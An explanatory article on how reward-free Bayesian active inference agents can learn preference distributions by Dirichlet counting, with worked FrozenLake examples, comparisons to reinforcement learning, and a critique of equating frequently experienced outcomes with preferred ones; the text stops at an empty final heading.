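# How Bayesian agents can learn what to prefer from their own experience, without a reward function

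## Goals written as probabilities instead of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the designer attaches to events, such as plus one for winning a game and minus one for losing it. A smaller line of research uses Bayesian agents that have no reward. These agents hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Their goals are also probabilities. Each agent has a distribution over the things that might happen to it, and the more probable an event is under that distribution, the more the agent prefers it. Some of these agents can learn the distribution by counting what they experience. Most of this research is part of active inference, a theory that grew out of Karl Friston's neuroscience and treats perception, action and learning as Bayesian inference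 under a single model of the world. Few experiments have tested learned preferences directly, and those ran in small simulated worlds.

### Why reward is hard to write down

Reinforcement learning assumes that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number, the reward, received over time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this the reward hypothesis in the field's standard textbook. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) object in *Active inference* that this is circular. For example, we might say that a person walks to the café because coffee is rewarding, when our evidence that coffee is rewarding is that they walk there.

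The practical problem with reward functions is worse than the philosophical one. A designer has to decide in advance what to reward in every situation the agent might meet. Sajid and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls a thermostat, where the designer must decide whether to reward it only for turning on the heating in winter. An agent with a badly specified reward can learn bad behaviour very efficiently. Most environments, unlike video games, don't come with a score, and Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) note in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that borrowing a reward function works well only in well-engineered environments.

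Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference avoids the problem by replacing the reward function with beliefs about preferred outcomes. But Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) argue in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that specifying those preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function".

### Outcomes, latent states and plans

Sajid and colleagues tested their agents on FrozenLake, a toy game from OpenAI's Gym library of practice environments. Their version is a grid of nine tiles. The agent starts on tile 1 and has at most 15 moves. A Frisbee lies on tile 6 and a hole on tile 8, or the other way round. The episode ends when the agent reaches either, and reaching the Frisbee scores 100.

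An outcome is what the agent observes at one time step. In this game, it consists of a grid position and a score, which can be positive, negative or neutral. A latent state is a condition of the world that the agent doesn't observe directly and has to infer from outcomes. Here it combines the agent's true tile with the "context", meaning which of the two tiles hides the Frisbee, so there are 18 latent states. The agent's generative model contains the probability of each outcome in each latent state and the probability of moving from one latent state to another after each action.

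Active inference papers use "policy" to mean a sequence of actions, such as right, right, down. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Calling the sequence a "plan" avoids confusing the two meanings.

When Sajid and colleagues swapped the positions of the Frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes, the active inference agent averaged 98.90 points, while a reinforcement learning agent that also tracked its uncertainty in Bayesian fashion averaged 64.39. The active inference agent's model included "context", so it could infer from one bad episode that the tiles had switched. The reinforcement learning agent had to gather enough new evidence to outweigh the old. The difference in scores therefore reflects the agents' models, and Sajid and colleagues concede that a more elaborate reinforcement learning agent might do as well.

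### From utility to probability

The goals live in a separate object, the preference distribution, written P(o|C). The o stands for an outcome and C for the parameters that encode what the agent prefers. A designer who thinks in utilities can convert them with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and then divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

P(o) = softmax(U(o)) = exp(U(o)) / Σ exp(U(o′))

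In FrozenLake, Sajid and colleagues gave the rewarding score, for reaching the goal, a utility of +4 nats and the unrewarding score, for falling in the hole, −4 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability that uses natural logarithms.) The difference is 8 nats, so the agent treats reaching the goal as e⁸, or about 2,981, times as probable as falling in the hole. If the neutral score has a utility of 0, the exponentials of the three utilities are 54.6 for the goal, 1 for the neutral score and 0.018 for the hole. Dividing each by their sum gives preference probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. Adding 10 to every utility would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between utilities.

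Saying that the agent prefers Frisbees means only that it has a distribution in which Frisbees are likely and acts to make its observations match that distribution. It treats the score as an ordinary observation. A second agent in the same lake, with the probabilities of the Frisbee and the hole swapped, would seek out the hole.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the literature uses P(o) both for the outcomes an agent prefers and for the outcomes its generative model predicts. These are usually different distributions, so the shared notation can mislead. Predictions change with every new observation, while preferences in most published agents stay fixed for the whole run. When an agent learns its preferences, both distributions change, and keeping them separate matters even more. From here on, Q denotes predictions and P(o|C) denotes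 preferences.

### How the agent scores a plan

For each plan π the agent computes a quantity called expected free energy, written G, and it favours plans for which G is low. One way of writing it is:

G(π) = D( Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C) ) + E( H(o|s) )

The first term, called risk, measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan diverge from the outcomes it prefers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of each outcome's predicted probability divided by its preferred probability, averaged over the predictions. It is zero when the predicted and preferred distributions are the same.

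The second term is ambiguity. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(o|s) is the uncertainty about outcomes that would remain even if the agent knew the latent state. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, illustrate ambiguity with a person who has lost some keys at night and looks first under the streetlight. The person can see whether the keys are there under the light but would learn little by looking in the dark, so a plan to search in the dark has higher ambiguity and scores worse.

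The other common form is:

G(π) = − (information gain) − E( ln P(o|C) )

Information gain is how much the agent expects the coming outcomes to change its beliefs about latent states. The last term is the average log preference of the outcomes it predicts, which takes the place of expected reward. The two forms are equal because the divergence already contains the entropy of the predicted outcomes, with a minus sign. Subtracting the ambiguity (the entropy that would remain if the state were known) from this entropy leaves the information that outcomes carry about states. An agent that is still learning its model's parameters also gets a bonus for plans that would give it information about them.

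Before its first episode, the FrozenLake agent has no idea which context it is in. If it walks to tile 6, it expects the Frisbee or the hole with equal probability. Counting only the final score, the average of +4 and −4 is 0, the same utility as standing still and collecting a neutral score, so a one-shot reward maximiser would be indifferent. But walking to tile 6 also reveals the context, which provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, while standing still provides none. Walking therefore has a lower G, 3.33 compared with 4.02 for staying put, which gives the agent a reason to explore without a separate exploration bonus.

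Last, the agent turns these scores into probabilities over plans, again with a softmax:

P(π) = softmax( −γ G(π) )

γ is the precision of plan selection, or how strongly the agent's choices favour the best-scoring plan. When γ is 1, the walk to tile 6 is twice as probable as standing still, and when γ is 4, it is 16 times as probable. When γ is near zero, the agent picks almost at random. The agents published by Torresan and colleagues also weigh how well each plan explains what they have already observed, then take the action with the highest total probability across all plans.

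The two forms of G above are algebraically equal, but the reason for minimising G remains unsettled. Champion and colleagues derived four published forms of G from one root definition. No one has yet justified that definition, and it allows only a limited class of preferences over outcomes. A second definition has a justification but yields only two of the four forms.

### Matching a distribution and maximising a reward

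A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state available, whereas an agent that minimises divergence tries to make its outcomes as varied as its preferences. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, connect this difference to probability matching in human choice experiments. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often pick the poorer option about a tenth of the time, although always picking the better one would earn more. Minimising a divergence produces the same behaviour.

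Suppose an agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.1 to a green light. A plan that always yields red has an average log preference of −0.11, while a plan that yields red nine times in ten and green otherwise has −0.33. A maximiser picks the plan with the higher average, which is the first. A matcher picks the plan whose outcome probabilities diverge least from the preferences. The divergence is 0.11 for the first plan and zero for the second, so the matcher picks the second.

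Expected free energy adds ambiguity to this divergence, which can change the agent's choice. If the mixture of lights is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the latent state, the ambiguity term adds 0.33 to the second plan, and the agent chooses steady red. It chooses the mixture only when the variety comes from states it is uncertain about, so that seeing the light gives it information about them. Sampling plans from a softmax can also make outcomes match preferences. If each plan leads to one certain outcome, G is −ln P(o|C), and an agent that samples its plans with γ = 1 will produce outcomes in exactly the proportions it prefers, while an agent that always takes the top plan will produce only its most preferred outcome.

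Millidge and colleagues show that matching and maximising become identical objectives in the limit of a sharply peaked preference distribution. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works this out in detail for preferences proportional to exp(βR), where R is reward and β is the precision of the preferences, which is distinct from γ. When the agent can observe states directly, G equals a constant, minus β times expected reward, minus the entropy of future states. So β sets how heavily reward counts relative to entropy. As β grows without limit, the plans with the lowest G all maximise reward, and entropy only breaks ties between them.

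Da Costa and colleagues prove that an agent using the standard scheme chooses optimally only when it plans one step ahead. This is because the scheme averages over every possible continuation of a plan, including foolish ones that the agent would never carry out. A recursive version called sophisticated inference, which assumes that later actions will also be good, is optimal over any finite horizon. Both proofs assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the world and infers states exactly.

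When an agent doesn't know its world, divergence can also make it overrate plans it has seldom tried. Torresan and colleagues put agents in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom right, four moves away. Of the 256 possible plans, 6 reach the goal. At some point, agents with a single fixed preference distribution rated failing plans they had seldom tried above successful ones.

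Suppose, for illustration, that the preferences put a probability of 0.92 on the goal tile and 0.01 on each of the other eight. A plan known to succeed still spends three steps on tiles the agent doesn't prefer, with a divergence of 4.6 nats each, and a fourth on the goal, with 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where a plan leads and spreads its belief evenly over all nine tiles, the divergence is 1.9 nats a step, or 7.6 in total. Lower divergence is better, so the plan with unknown results scores better than the one known to succeed. The agents in the experiment mostly managed despite this, because they picked actions by adding up support across plans, but the share of them reaching the goal fell sharply around episode 50 before it recovered.

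Torresan and colleagues gave some agents a different preference distribution for each time step, each concentrated on the next tile along a path. From episode 8 onward, all of these agents reached the goal every time, but they learned less about the rest of the grid. For agents without a route to follow, spreading preference over tiles near the goal helped only a little. These results come from ten agents of each kind on a grid of nine tiles.

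### The same lake under six sets of goals

Sajid and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between rewards and preferences. They varied the rewards for the goal, the hole and ordinary ice, and converted each set into preferences for the active inference agent. The resulting preferences were weaker than the ±4 nats above. A reward of −100 became a log preference of −ln 5, about −1.6 nats.

Two reinforcement learning agents served as baselines. The first, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each state, and has no model of the world. The second, a Bayesian agent, keeps probability distributions over how the world works and where the reward is, draws samples from them, and acts on the average of the solutions for those samples. The table shows the average score for 100 agents over 100 episodes.

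| Reward: goal / hole / ice | Active inference | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 44.00 | 39.94 | 0 |
| 0 / −100 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 99.50 | 99.74 | 95.32 |
| 100 / −100 / 0 | 99.52 | 99.77 | 95.56 |
| 100 / 0 / −10 | 99.47 | 99.89 | 96.00 |
| 100 / −100 / −10 | 99.58 | 99.79 | 96.47 |

When the goal has a positive value, Q-learning needs about three and a half moves per episode, and the two Bayesian agents need about three, the fewest possible. Their scores are also nearly identical. At least in this game, these results strongly support Torresan's view that it hardly matters whether goals are given as rewards or as log-probabilities, provided the agents have the same goals and similar models of the world.

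In the top row, every reward is zero, so Q-learning has nothing to learn from. It walks in circles until time runs out and scores 0. The active inference agent scores 44.00, meaning that it ended up at the Frisbee in 44% of episodes. It had no preference between the Frisbee and the hole, so this score is not quite a measure of success. The row does show that an agent with a model and no preferences keeps exploring. The Bayesian reinforcement learner also does this and scores 39.94, so exploring without reward is not unique to active inference.

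In the second row, the only instruction is to avoid the hole. All three kinds of agent learn to avoid it, but none ever fetches the Frisbee. The Bayesian agents know that the hole is on tile 6 or tile 8, so they stay away from both until time runs out. This result should worry a designer, because writing the goal as a distribution didn't make up for specifying it badly.

### Where a preference distribution can come from

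Designers usually specify an agent's preferences by hand. Mazzaglia and colleagues distinguish preferences over outcomes from preferences over latent states. A snapshot of the desired situation may be enough to specify a preference over outcomes, but agents have trouble matching snapshots when the observations are as rich as camera images. Preferences over latent states require the designer to know the agent's internal model.

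A designer can also copy preferences from an existing reward function, as in the table above, or treat the reward signal as one of the agent's observations and make its highest value the preferred one. This is popular for agents that play standard benchmark games, but the preferences inherit any flaws in the reward. An agent can also learn preferences from demonstrations by watching an expert and inferring which states the expert was trying to reach.

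An agent can also learn its preferences from its own experience, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters work as counts of past outcomes. This source of preferences requires the least work from the designer, and researchers have studied it very little. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues wrote that active inference agents in general cannot learn what they should do. They cited two exceptions, one of which learned from experts, and left Dirichlet preferences to future research.

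## How conjugate priors turn experience into preferences

An agent that learns its preferences has to revise them each time something happens to it. Bayes' theorem determines the correct revision, but calculating it usually involves an integral that can't be solved exactly. Agents that learn by counting avoid the integral by starting from a conjugate prior, which reduces the calculation to addition.

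### Priors that keep their form

A prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before the data come in, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. A prior is conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions, whatever the data are. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) formalised the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* for decisions that combine a manager's judgement with sample data. They wanted a family of priors that was flexible enough to express the manager's beliefs, made the posterior easy to compute, and had parameters that were easy to interpret.

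Raiffa and Schlaifer construct a prior from the probability of the data. If a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, a particular sequence of n tosses with r heads has probability p^r × (1−p)^(n−r). They treat this expression as a function of p and rescale it to make a prior. This prior has the same form as evidence from an earlier sample, so multiplying it by the probability of a new sample adds the exponents. Seven heads in ten tosses followed by two heads in five gives the same posterior as nine heads in fifteen.

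Diaconis and Ylvisaker, in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, give the usual definition of a conjugate family as one that is "closed under sampling". This is a weak requirement, since the family of all probability distributions also meets it. In a useful family, a short list of numbers identifies each member. *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* points out that the family must also be able to describe what the experimenter knew beforehand, so mathematical convenience is not a sufficient reason for choosing it. According to *Analytically-Tractable Bayesian Models*, most Bayesian problems need numerical methods or approximations, and most of the exceptions involve conjugate priors.

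Exact updating with little computation matters more to an agent than to a statistician with a finished data set, because the agent acts, observes, updates and plans again, perhaps thousands of times, and each plan depends on the latest update. With a conjugate prior, the agent can discard its raw history and keep only a summary, which it can combine with a summary of new observations. The order of the observations does not affect the result.

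Even in FrozenLake, a conjugate prior greatly reduces how much an agent has to store and compute. To track its preferences over the nine tiles, the agent stores nine numbers and changes one of them after each observation. If it instead listed every possible preference distribution in steps of one percentage point, the list would have about 350 billion entries, and the agent would have to reweight them after every observation.

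### Deriving the counting rule

Suppose each outcome falls into one of K categories, with unknown probabilities θ₁ to θ_K that sum to one. The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over such lists of probabilities. Its density is:

p(θ) = (1 / B(α)) × θ₁^(α₁−1) × … × θ_K^(α_K−1)

The αs are positive numbers called pseudo-counts, one for each category, and B(α) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one.

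Now the agent observes n₁ outcomes in category 1, n₂ in category 2 and so on. If every outcome is an independent draw from the same θ, the probability of the whole sequence is:

p(data | θ) = θ₁^n₁ × … × θ_K^n_K

Bayes' theorem makes the posterior proportional to the prior times this probability. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so:

p(θ | data) ∝ θ₁^(α₁+n₁−1) × … × θ_K^(α_K+n_K−1)

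This is another Dirichlet density, with each αᵢ replaced by αᵢ+nᵢ. Its normalizing constant, B(α+n), has a known formula, so the agent doesn't need to solve an integral. It just adds the number of times it saw each category to that category's pseudo-count.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, use this result to learn preferences in an agent design called Pepper. Their rule has one extra parameter:

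new count = old count + learning rate × observed category

The observed category term is 1 for the category the agent has just seen and 0 for all others. With a learning rate of 1, this is exactly the Bayesian update above.

In their earlier FrozenLake study, Sajid and colleagues also put Dirichlet distributions over preferences. They started every preference count at 1 and every count in the agent's model of how latent states produce outcomes at 5. Both priors are flat, but an observation changes the preferences more than the model. With three possible scores, one observation raises the preference for that score from 33% to 50%, but raises a probability in the model only from 33% to 37.5%.

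The derivation assumes that outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as with repeated tosses of a coin. This assumption fails when an agent acts on its preferences, because each change in its preferences can change which outcomes it meets next. The update is still simple addition, but the result is no longer simply an estimate of a fixed fact about the world.

### From counts to log preferences

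To plan, the agent needs preference probabilities, and a Dirichlet distribution describes a whole range of possible ones. The simplest way to get a single set is to take the mean:

E(θᵢ) = αᵢ / α₀

Here α₀ is the sum of the counts. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) describes agents that use this mean to turn the counts in their generative models into working probabilities.

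But expected free energy contains the logarithm of the preferences, so an agent that is uncertain about its preferences can average the logarithm directly:

E(ln θᵢ) = ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(α₀)

ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For whole-number counts no special software is necessary, because the difference between two digamma values is a sum of fractions. For example, ψ(4) − ψ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3.

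The average of a logarithm is always lower than the logarithm of the average, unless there is no uncertainty, because logarithms fall steeply near zero. A possible probability of 0.001 barely changes the mean, but its log is −6.9, which lowers the average log much more. The effect is largest for categories with small counts, so an agent that uses expected logs will rate rarely seen outcomes lower than an agent that uses the log of the mean.

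### Nine holes

An agent in FrozenLake might start with one pseudo-count each for the goal, the hole and a neutral score, written Dir(1, 1, 1). If it then observes nine holes and nothing else, its counts become 1, 10 and 1 with a learning rate of 1.

The mean preference for the hole is now 10/12, or 83.3%, and the goal and the neutral score have 8.3% each. The hole is ten times as probable as the goal, so the agent prefers it by ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The expected log probabilities are −0.19 for the hole and −3.02 for the goal, a difference of 2.83 nats. That difference is ψ(10) − ψ(1), which equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9.

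This learned preference is opposite in direction to the hand-written one, which is much stronger at 8 nats, or 2,981 to 1. The table shows how the learned preference would grow if the agent kept falling into holes and never saw anything else.

| Holes observed | Counts: goal, hole, neutral | Log of the mean ratio (nats) | Difference in expected logs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
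| 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1, 10, 1 | 2.30 | 2.83 |
| 99 | 1, 100, 1 | 4.61 | 5.18 |
| 999 | 1, 1,000, 1 | 6.91 | 7.48 |
| 2,980 | 1, 2,981, 1 | 8.00 | 8.58 |

Preference strength grows with the logarithm of experience. Each tenfold increase in the hole count adds 2.3 nats, so the first hole moves the preference by 0.69 nats and the hundredth by 0.01. To match the strength of the hand-written preference, an agent that uses the mean needs 2,980 holes, and one that uses expected logs needs 1,674. With one final score per episode, even 1,674 holes would take more than three times as many episodes as the 500-episode runs in the FrozenLake study.

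These numbers also hold only if the agent never reaches the goal. If it falls into the hole 900 times and reaches the goal 100 times, the counts are 901 and 101, and the log of their ratio is 2.19 nats. More experience in the same proportions can raise this only towards its limit of ln 9, or about 2.20. A very strong learned preference therefore requires a long and very lopsided history.

A weak preference can still be decisive. Suppose two plans differ only in their last outcome, with one certain to end in the hole and the other at the goal. After encountering the hole nine times, an agent that uses the mean and samples its plans with a precision γ of 1 picks the hole ten times as often as the goal. With a γ of 4, it picks the hole 10,000 times as often. An agent that always takes the best-scoring plan picks the hole every time, and would do so after encountering it just once.

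Curiosity can offset such a preference, but not for long. Suppose one plan would reveal where the Frisbee is, for a gain of 0.69 nats, and end at the goal, while another would reveal nothing and end in the hole. The two plans would tie if the agent had ended in the hole once before, and the agent would favor the second plan if it had ended there twice.

### What the total count means

The ratios between counts determine what the agent prefers, and the total count determines how firmly it holds those preferences. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, which presents a software library for building these agents, describes these as the shape and the scale of the counts.

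An agent with counts of 1, 10 and 1 and an agent with counts of 10, 100 and 10 both have a mean preference of 83.3% for the hole. The standard deviation is 10.3 percentage points for the first agent and 3.4 for the second. If each agent then reaches the goal once, the first agent's mean preference for the goal rises from 8.3% to 15.4%, while the second's rises only to 9.1%.

This kind of confidence is different from strength of preference, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because active inference papers call both "precision". For example, an agent with counts of 100, 100 and 100 has good evidence for having no preference, while an agent with counts of 1, 10 and 1 has a clear preference based on little evidence.

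Raiffa and Schlaifer use an example to show how much the total of the prior counts matters. A bettor offers odds of 3 to 1 that the Democrats will win more than half the vote. Those odds fit a prior equivalent to 118.5 voters, 62.9 of them Democrats, but they also fit one equivalent to 16 voters, 9.4 of them Democrats. Then a poll of 100 people finds 45 Democrats. The expected Democratic share falls from 53.1% to 49.4% under the 118.5-voter prior, and from 58.8% to 46.9% under the 16-voter prior. A bettor who would now give 3 to 1 against the Democrats must have had something like the 16-voter prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend testing a prior on imagined samples like this before using it, and a designer could test an agent's starting counts in the same way.

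They also warn against reading the total too literally as a quantity of information. With a coin, the size of a sample could be measured equally well by the number of tosses or the number of heads. A starting count of 1 acts as one imagined sighting when the agent uses the mean. If the agent instead used the single most probable list of preferences, starting counts of 1 would have no effect, and seeing one hole would give the hole a probability of 100% and the goal a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no amount of information could persuade the agent to risk reaching the goal.

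Under the plain counting rule, the total only grows. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) notes that this makes the agent steadily more confident in its model, which is fine as long as the environment stays much the same. When the environment changes, old counts make the agent slower to adapt. Sajid and colleagues found that their Bayesian reinforcement learner, which kept pseudo-counts for where the reward was, took longer to recover after each successive swap of the Frisbee and the hole. Those counts tracked facts about the lake, but counts for preferences work the same way. After nine holes, an agent needs nine goals to become indifferent again, and after 500 holes it needs 500. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) describes the same problem and mentions letting old counts decay as a remedy.

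### What the learning rate does

The learning rate is the amount each observation adds to its count. With a rate of 0.5, observing nine holes raises the hole count from 1 to 5.5, and the log of the mean ratio is 1.70 nats. With a rate of 10, the count rises to 91, and the log ratio is 4.51 nats.

Any rate other than 1 departs from the exact Bayesian update. With a rate of 10, the agent counts each hole as ten independent holes, so it ends up more confident than its evidence justifies. A rate below 1 makes the agent less confident than the exact update would, which might be a sensible correction when successive observations are nearly identical, as when an agent stays in the same place for several time steps.

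Raising the learning rate resembles lowering the starting counts. With a starting count of 0.1 for each category and a rate of 1, the counts after nine holes are 0.1, 9.1 and 0.1. The ratio is 91 to 1, the same as with starting counts of 1 and a rate of 10. But the total is ten times smaller, so this agent would change its preferences more readily if it began to reach the goal.

Small starting counts have a much larger effect under expected logs. The first sighting of a category raises its expected log, relative to the unseen categories, by one divided by its starting count. That is 1 nat for a starting count of 1 and 10 nats for a starting count of 0.1. With the smaller count, one fall into a hole would produce a stronger preference than the one Sajid and colleagues wrote by hand. Under the mean, the same fall gives only 2.40 nats. Growth is still logarithmic after that first jump, but the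 slow build-up in the table depends on starting at 1. A designer who picks a small starting count because it looks uninformative could get an agent with extreme preferences after one episode.

### Acting on uncertain preferences

Both formulas replace a range of possible preferences with one number per category. The agent can instead keep the range and, each time it needs preferences, draw one list of probabilities from its Dirichlet distribution and plan as if those were its preferences. This is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing under uncertainty. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues compute preferences this way in Pepper.

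With counts of 1, 1 and 1, every possible preference distribution is equally likely, and half of the draws will rank the goal above the hole. That share falls to a quarter after one fall into a hole, and to one in 1,024 after nine. An agent that samples will therefore often act against the preference its counts favour when it has little experience, but almost never once the counts are lopsided. An agent that uses the mean would favour the hole from the first fall onwards.

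If the agent drew many lists and averaged their logarithms, it would get the expected logs that the digamma formula gives. An agent using the formula acts on that average every time, while a sampling agent acts on one draw at a time, so its choices vary.

### Preferences over quantities

Counting suits outcomes that fall into categories, but many things an agent might care about, such as temperature, vary continuously. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues note that any exponential family would allow the same kind of exact updating. Exponential families include the categorical, Gaussian and Poisson distributions. Under some technical conditions, a fixed number of running totals is enough to summarise any amount of data from these families, and the agent updates by adding to those totals. The agents in their experiments used only categories, so the experiments did not test continuous preferences.

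The Gaussian shows how it would work. Suppose an agent learns its preferred temperature from the temperatures it experiences, and that it already knows how much the readings vary. Its prior has a mean m′ and a weight n′, which plays the part of the total count. After n readings with an average of m, the new mean is:

m″ = (n′m′ + nm) / (n′ + n)

The new weight is n′ + n. If the agent starts with a preferred temperature of 20°C and a weight of 4, then takes six readings that average 25°C, its preferred temperature becomes (4×20 + 6×25) / 10 = 23°C. The posterior mean is always a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of the data. Diaconis and Ylvisaker showed that this linear relationship characterises conjugate priors for exponential families in general, and the Dirichlet mean follows it too.

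More readings make the agent surer about the centre of its Gaussian preference, but they don't narrow the preference below the known variation of the readings. To learn the width as well, the agent would need a prior over both the mean and the variance, which Raiffa and Schlaifer also provide. A Gaussian has only one peak, so an agent that spent half its time at 20°C and half at 30°C would come to prefer 25°C, which it might never have experienced. With temperature bands and a Dirichlet prior, it would prefer 20°C and 30°C equally.

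### What conjugacy leaves difficult

Updating learned preferences takes very little computation, but this doesn't reduce the computation needed for planning. The number of possible plans multiplies with each extra step. With four actions, a full-length FrozenLake episode of 15 steps allows more than a billion plans. Sajid and colleagues kept this manageable by giving their agent a limited set of plans and dropping any that became less than 1/128 as probable as the best one. The agent still had to score each remaining plan.

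An agent with preferences over latent states, rather than outcomes, can't see which count to raise and has to infer it. Exact inference is often infeasible, so most of these agents approximate it. The ActiveInference.jl library, for instance, adjusts its estimate until the estimate stops changing much or, by default, ten rounds have passed.

An agent that is unsure which state it is in can divide an observation among the possible states. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes these "soft counts" for agents learning how states produce outcomes. If an agent used them to learn preferences, and thought it was 70% likely to be in one state and 30% likely to be in another, it would add 0.7 to the first state's count and 0.3 to the second's. The resulting Dirichlet posterior is an approximation. The exact posterior would be a mixture of two Dirichlet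 distributions, one for each state, and would grow with every further ambiguous observation.

Soft counts also depend on accurate inference. Da Costa and colleagues point out that an agent that misjudges its state will add counts in the wrong places. They were discussing how an agent learns which outcomes each state produces, but preference counts have the same weakness. For example, an agent that mistakes the hole for safe ice will come to prefer what it believes is safe ice.

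Something must also determine which categories the agent counts. In *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022) distinguish inferring the current state, learning parameters by counting, and structure learning, which means deciding what the model should contain. They list preferences among the parameters an agent can learn by counting. For structure learning, their agents began with an overly detailed model and removed the parts whose complexity wasn't justified. Conjugate priors help because an agent can compare a simpler model with its current one using the counts it already has. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) uses the same shortcut to choose among candidate models. In both cases, someone must still supply the initial model or the candidates. An agent with counts only for the goal, the hole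 and a neutral score cannot learn to prefer a fourth outcome.

Even a flat prior depends on how the designer divides the world into categories. With three categories and a count of 1 for each, the hole starts with a third of the preference. If the designer splits the neutral score into "start" and "ice", the hole starts with a quarter. After nine observations of the hole, its share is then 77% instead of 83%, although its ratio to the goal is still ten to one. The agent can easily merge categories later by adding their counts, but splitting one is harder because a single count doesn't record which events belonged to which part.

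A practical advantage is that people can read and change the counts. A designer who finds counts of 1, 10 and 1 can see that the agent has learned to prefer the hole, and can undo this by changing the 10 back to a 1. Not all common software supports preference learning yet. When its release paper was published, ActiveInference.jl could learn an agent's model of the world by counting, but not its preferences.

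The counts are informative only if the designer knows what each category covers. A count of 10 for "positive score" doesn't distinguish between scores from finding the Frisbee and scores from a faulty sensor. When a neural network forms the categories, as it does for latent states in Pepper, the designer may be able to read every count without knowing what the agent has learned to prefer.

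## Treating what happened as what is preferred

An agent that starts with a count of 1 for each outcome and then falls into the hole nine times has counts of 10 for the hole, 1 for the goal and 1 for a neutral score, so it prefers the hole. The arithmetic is correct, but the counting rule treats each fall as evidence that the agent prefers falling, without justifying this. When someone tosses a coin, each head is evidence about the coin's bias because the bias helped to produce it. The agent's falls aren't evidence of a preference in this way, because it started with flat preferences and had no hidden liking for holes that could have produced them.

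### From reachable to preferred

Sajid and colleagues justify this step in their FrozenLake paper. An agent can learn which kinds of outcome it is able to achieve, and these become its preferences because achievable outcomes "underwrite the agent's viability in that environment". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The agent has reached these outcomes.
2. Outcomes that an agent can reach sustain it.
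3. An agent should expect, and therefore seek, the outcomes that sustain it.

It follows that the agent should prefer the outcomes it has reached.

Whatever happened to an agent was possible for it, but "reached" suggests that the agent brought the outcome about, and a count doesn't record whether it did. In a longer set of runs by Sajid and colleagues, with the Frisbee always on tile 6, an agent ended up in the hole about half the time even though it had no preferences.

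How often an outcome has occurred is also a poor measure of how achievable it is. Tiles 6 and 8 are both three moves from the start, so the hole and the Frisbee are equally easy to reach. An agent that has fallen nine times and never found the Frisbee still prefers the hole by ten to one.

The idea that reachable outcomes sustain an agent comes from biology, where it is more plausible. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) start from the premise that a living thing can occupy only a limited range of states, as a fish must stay in water. They interpret the equilibrium distribution of an agent's states, which no longer changes over time, as the share of time the agent spends in each state. For an animal that has survived a long time, the states it has been in are a fairly good guide to the states it can live in.

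Treating what happened most often as what is preferred only works because the fish that spent most of their time on land died, so their experience isn't in the record. In FrozenLake, an agent that falls into the hole starts the next episode unharmed on tile 1, so its failures stay in the record. A handful of episodes is also far too few to approach equilibrium. For example, a newly hatched fish that spent nine of its first ten minutes stranded on a mudbank would learn to prefer air if it inferred its preferences from how often it had been in each place.

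Earlier work on active inference didn't rely on an agent's own experience to establish its preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, the researchers specify the distribution of desired states. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* goes further and holds that what an agent finds surprising "does not have to be learned because it defines the agent". In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) suggest that slower processes shape an agent's beliefs about the states it should occupy. The slowest is natural selection, which in effect compares whole models of the world over generations. According to *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, preferences linked to survival, such as being full rather than starving, are probably hardwired, while others may change. So evolution would supply the preferences that matter most and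 experience might adjust the rest, whereas an agent that starts with flat counts has only its experience to learn from.

The remaining premise is that an agent seeks the outcomes it expects. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* makes this true by definition, since it describes desired outcomes as simply those an agent believes in advance that it will obtain. But "expect" then has two meanings. Someone with a chronic illness who has been in pain on many days may expect pain tomorrow without seeking it. Past frequencies support expectations in this ordinary sense. The argument only works if they also support expectations in the special sense, where expecting an outcome means acting to bring it about, and none of the premises gives a reason to think they do.

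### Predictions, preferences and habits

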